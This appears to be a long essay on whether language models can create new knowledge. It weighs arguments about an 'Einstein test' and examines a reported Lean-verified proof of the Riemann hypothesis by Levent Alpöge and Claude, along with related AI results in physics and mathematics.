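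Zahavy thinks the models can't produce the assumptions themselves. In 1907 Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, realised that this person would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy argues that Einstein got there by simulating a bodily sensation for which no words yet existed, and that a model confined to text has no sensations to simulate.

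This creates a problem for Hassabis's test. Einstein published his idea in the review article he was writing in 1907, so the training data for a system trained on everything up to 1911 would include it. The system could then pass by doing mainly the work that Zahavy already concedes machines can do. The 1901 version is harder because Einstein hadn't yet published the assumptions behind special relativity. But it is also easier in one way, because physics already had a glaring anomaly after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether in 1887.

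Zahavy's case that the jump is impossible for language models is weaker than his account of why it is hard, and he offers no experiment. Einstein said that words played no part in his thinking, but that doesn't rule out reaching the same idea through words. The thought experiment can be stated in two sentences, and books from before 1907 describe falls, lifts and weight in great detail. Othello-GPT formed a usable representation of the board from lists of moves, so a model could conceivably form a usable representation of falling from descriptions. We don't know whether any model has one good enough for this purpose.

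Zahavy's remedy is an interactive world model, in which a system could cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens. He points to Genie, a DeepMind system that generates environments one can act in. But he says that video models show apples falling only because apples usually fall in their training data. A lift simulated by a model trained on ordinary footage would have the same weakness. He hopes that later versions will contain consistent physics, but the proposal remains untested until someone builds one.

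### Choosing the question

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that something is missing but don't think it is creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into three categories: new solutions and predictions, such as AlphaFold's protein structures; new laws and formulas, such as Kepler's; and new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. The third category corresponds closely to what Boden called transformational creativity. By their count, AI has made discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third.

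They also see the field moving away from the third category. Earlier programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched for explicit equations, while the most celebrated recent systems predict protein structures or the weather without stating any law. People chose to build these systems because accurate predictions are immediately useful, so the trend is poor evidence about what language models could do.

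Shalyt and colleagues argue that a computer can generate as many new ideas as anyone likes, and that the scarce skill is judging which idea deserves years of work. A physicist has to estimate how hard an idea will be to develop, whether it will lead anywhere and whether anyone could test it. They point out that good physicists do this by a "gut feeling" they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. This objection is more specific than Zahavy's and better fits the evidence about training on human text. The star puzzle also became hard because the training examples left out the steps that mattered.

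They also argue, less convincingly, that next-token prediction and training on human feedback both push a model towards the consensus, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. Preference training may well push a model that way, and so does a low sampling temperature. But next-token prediction only teaches the model to give each opinion the probability it has in that context, and the web contains plenty of eccentric opinions. A new theory is difficult to reach because it doesn't appear in the text at all, so any probability it receives has to come from generalisation.

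Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting a system propose temporary axioms, work out their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms when they lead to contradictions. Proof checkers such as Lean test whether a conclusion follows from fixed axioms, but can't show that the axioms need replacing. The proposal would also provide a reward for reinforcement learning, at least for ruling out theories that contradict themselves or the data.

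### Few people would pass

Hassabis's test is a strange standard for general intelligence, because almost none of the thousands of physicists with access to the literature of 1911 came close to general relativity. One exception was the mathematician David Hilbert, who by 1915 was competing with Einstein to find its equations. *The Einstein Test* (2025), an earlier proposal under the same name, treats the ability to reproduce such achievements as a strong sign of superintelligence. Elon Musk reportedly made the same objection to Hassabis, according to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article on the test.

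Hassabis could answer that his definition covers everything human brains can do, including what Einstein's did. On that definition the test is reasonable. But if general intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains that people handle, a system could have it and still fail the test, as nearly everyone would. A clean pass would be powerful evidence against the claim that nothing new can come from training on human text, but a failure would neither strengthen nor weaken that claim.

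The test also consists of a single question. Even a pass that looked clean might be partly due to luck or to one page of later text in the training data, and researchers couldn't repeat the test with another discovery like general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues propose instead placing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether they can invent simple theories of them. No existing text could contain the answers. Researchers could build hundreds of such worlds, some much easier than ours, and test physicists on the same worlds to see how many pass.

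## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026: did a language model produce something new?

An unsolved problem in mathematics is a fair test for an ordinary modern model, unlike the Einstein test, because no text contains the solution and a computer can check an answer without a new experiment. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Volunteers verified the proof by computer within a day. Nobody yet understands all of it, so we know much more about whether it is correct than about how original it is.

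### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 percent of the first 100 whole numbers but only 7.8 percent of the first million. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. In an example from Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion numbers and is off by only about 38,000.

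If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error for the primes up to x is always less than √x · ln x / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is well below it. People can check the limit for particular values of x by counting primes, but they need a proof to cover every x.

Bernhard Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of what is now called the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the sum

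ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The same function can be written as a product over the primes, so it contains information about how they are spread out. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied where it equals zero. It is easy to show that it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

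Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows roughly like x to the power of the zero's real part. If all the real parts are 1/2, the error stays close to √x. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would eventually produce far larger errors.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These describe primes that follow a pattern, such as those ending in 7.

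### Checking seventeen million lines

Instead of a paper, Alpöge published a four-page note and a proof written in Lean. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A Lean proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, which applies fixed rules literally, with a language model, which works statistically. Readers can therefore accept the kernel's result without trusting Claude.

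A Lean proof can still mislead in other ways. The code might prove an easier statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis, it might rely on a hidden, unproved assumption, or the kernel might have a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, describes how volunteers dealt with these risks. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean. The organisations behind both endorsed the statement.

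- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib. That version was already there in 2025, when Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the project that produced it, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
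- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted that file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of further checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. An error would have to get past every program that checked the proof, so the proof is almost certainly correct.

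The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis and doesn't mention the generalized one, but Sutherland's log covers five main theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. Similar conjectures about much wider families of functions remain unproved, although Alpöge expects his method to extend to some of them.

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a human-readable account of the proof by December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

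### An old method with a missing part

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In that setting, the hypothesis limits how many solutions certain equations can have.

Stepanov's trick was to build a polynomial that has a root at every solution, with each of these roots repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,050 has at most 1,050 roots, counting repeats. If it has a tenfold root at every solution, there can be at most 105 solutions. If each root occurred only once, the limit would be 1,050. The number of times a root is repeated is called its multiplicity, and the proof depends mostly on making it high.

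Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, since a repeated root is also a root of the derivative. But there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so they couldn't simply apply the same argument to ordinary primes. Alpöge's proof uses a long chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry.

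### Who did what

Alpöge writes in his note that he had planned to work on this problem since his student days. He says he set out to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the project to the corresponding setting for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

Alpöge singles out the length of the chain as Claude's contribution. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested using √X theta lifts, or a million when X is a trillion. Press accounts differ on who thought of the chain itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with both. Alpöge writes that earlier ideas "led us" to try it, without specifying whose idea it was.

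An OpenAI model may also have contributed an argument that the proof built on. The timeline in the note runs from 6 October to 16 November, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies the first entry as work that OpenAI released that day.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the collaboration to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in press coverage quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* An earlier attempt gives this view some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to try the hypothesis and had failed, though it found a smaller result about the zeros. The attempt Alpöge guided succeeded three months later. But the model may also have improved in between, and Alpöge had OpenAI's October work to draw on, so the comparison doesn't show how much his guidance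 mattered.

Nearly everything known about the division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude and made his announcement the day after its shares began trading. His account isn't obviously self-serving, since he gives away much of the credit for something he says he had dreamed of doing. But Lean can't check his account, and Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* points out that the announcement didn't make clear how much computing power the work took. If Claude first explored thousands of failed approaches, its success would owe more to search and less to insight than the note suggests.

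### A proof nobody has understood

Alpöge says he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof, especially automorphic forms, the symmetrical functions that theta lifts act on. He describes Claude's part by paraphrasing a machine-written summary, and warns that the description might make no sense. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

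Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

Some of the difficulty may come from the way the code was written. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team of mathematicians compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. He doesn't name the team, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is right, most of the 17 million lines are unnecessary, and people may be able to understand the argument fairly soon. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already published a draft explanation of the methods.

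### Is it new?

The proof is new in Boden's historical sense, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Claude can't have memorized it. The only known rival is a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician who had shown it to colleagues months earlier. Masullo avoided using AI on the draft, and Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, says it takes a completely different approach from Claude's proof.

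The kind of novelty is harder to identify. In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In Boden's terms, a new type of mathematics could be transformational creativity, while a new connection would be combinational.

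Early evidence suggests that the proof combines existing ideas. IBTimes Australia reports that reviewers see results from across modern number theory in it, and that a core idea is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, which are statements like Stepanov's about equations in function fields. Mathematicians had hoped to do this for decades but didn't know how. The proof's chain of theta lifts, which grows with the size of the problem, may turn out to be a new technique. The joint statement refers to "new ideas in this proof", but it was written to certify correctness, and Understanding AI judges that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to assess its ideas.

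Almost every theorem that people have proved in the last century follows from axioms they already had, just as this proof follows from axioms in Claude's training data. A sceptic who says that the proof therefore only rearranges existing material, even if its technique is new, would have to say the same about the work of nearly all mathematicians.

Claude also could not have found the proof by blindly trying combinations until Lean accepted one. Even if the shorter version is real and each of its 76,000 lines had only two possible forms, there would be 2^76,000 candidates, a number with nearly 22,900 digits. Checking smaller pieces separately makes the search much easier, but someone or something has to propose pieces worth checking.

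### Gluons and hundreds of manuscripts

Two other results from 2026 help to separate the parts played by people and models.

In February, Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca and colleagues published *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a preprint in theoretical physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together, and an amplitude is a number physicists use to calculate how likely a particular collision is. Physicists usually assumed that one type of amplitude was always zero in the simplest approximation. Guevara and colleagues found exceptions when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment can't happen in ordinary space and time, but it is possible in a mathematical variant with two time dimensions.

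The physicists chose the question, made the surprising observation and worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand, which gave long, messy expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, simplified these and guessed a short formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof, and the physicists checked that the formula satisfied known consistency conditions.

OpenAI's release of 6 October involved less visible human work. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, while Quanta counted 377 results and Understanding AI counted 706. The counts probably differ because the outlets used different rules. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. OpenAI listed only itself as the author, but a spokesperson told Quanta that one of the papers resulted from the work of everyone at the company.

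The most important of these results is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis says roughly that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros stay below some fixed number smaller than 1, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, describes how experts have studied the proof closely. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

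The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any proof would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and some of the techniques came from his work with Radziwiłł. This is the best documented case of combinational creativity in a language model, because people who understand the proof can identify where its parts came from.

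| Result | Known human contribution | The model's contribution | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon amplitudes | Question, key observation, worked examples | General formula and proof | Checked by the physicists |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Earlier published techniques; direct help unclear | The manuscripts | Lean for many; experts for the quasi-Riemann proof; others uncertain |
| Riemann hypothesis | Choice of problem and general approach | Length of the chain and much of the technical argument | Lean for the whole proof; no full human account |

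Mathematicians disagree about how using earlier techniques affects who deserves credit for a proof. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, states that credit belongs to people and that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result. Discussing an OpenAI model's earlier disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, Fields Medalist Tim Gowers agreed that the model had used difficult mathematics developed by people, but thought that no person should get credit for the solution itself. Among mathematicians, too, whoever proves a theorem gets the credit for it, however many earlier results the proof cites.

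### What this says about prediction

These results refute the claim that a system trained on human text cannot produce anything beyond existing human knowledge. The earlier experiments with chess and invented facts were not conclusive, because the models only cancelled out people's errors or combined a couple of known facts. Mathematicians had all the published ingredients of the quasi-Riemann proof but had failed for generations to combine them.

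These results don't show that next-token prediction was enough, because models such as Claude are also trained with reinforcement learning, Alpöge chose the direction, and the model could use a program that detects mistakes.

At ten tokens per line, the proof's 17 million lines are about 170 million tokens. By LeCun's formula, a model that couldn't repair its mistakes would need to average no more than one fatal error per 245 million tokens or so to have an even chance of writing a proof that long correctly. No language model is nearly that reliable, so Claude must have used Lean, or some other check, to find and fix many errors.

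To measure what prediction contributed, researchers would have to repeat the project with parts of the system removed, for example by giving a base model the same guidance and access to Lean. Nobody has reported doing this. Pretraining is still a reasonable explanation for the breadth of the result, since the proof draws on many distant areas of number theory. Pure imitation may therefore have a limit, but that limit doesn't apply to systems that use imitation as a starting point.

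### Solving a problem and posing one

The main remaining objection is that theorem proving is unusually well suited to machines. Riemann had already stated the question precisely, and a computer can check whether an answer is right. Scientific problems often have neither advantage. Understanding AI suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could prove the hardest theorems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

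Forecasts show how uneven these abilities can be. According to thezvi, Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent shortly before the announcement. People did little better, as Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date five weeks earlier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". That would include much of engineering and some of physics, where a new theory can be tested against existing measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit. But the argument is weaker for slow physical experiments, which Silver and Sutton acknowledged as a difficulty, than for tests as quick and definite as a Lean check.

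The objection about posing questions also has a partial answer. A long proof contains many smaller statements that nobody has asked about before, and whoever writes it has to decide which are worth proving. Claude's August result also answered a question its users hadn't asked, although they had told it which problem to work on. Neither example comes close to what Riemann did in 1859, when he saw that the way to understand the primes was to ask about the zeros of a function.

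Inventing a theory of nature is even further from what the Riemann proof achieved. The proof leaves the axioms of mathematics unchanged, so it doesn't test Zahavy's claim that language models can't jump to new ones. The gluon result is about physics, but it works out a consequence of an accepted theory. It weakens one version of the objection, because the model guessed the general formula before anyone had proved it. Guessing a law from a few cases is a large part of what theorists do. But the physicists, not the model, suspected that a quantity everyone took to be zero might not be.
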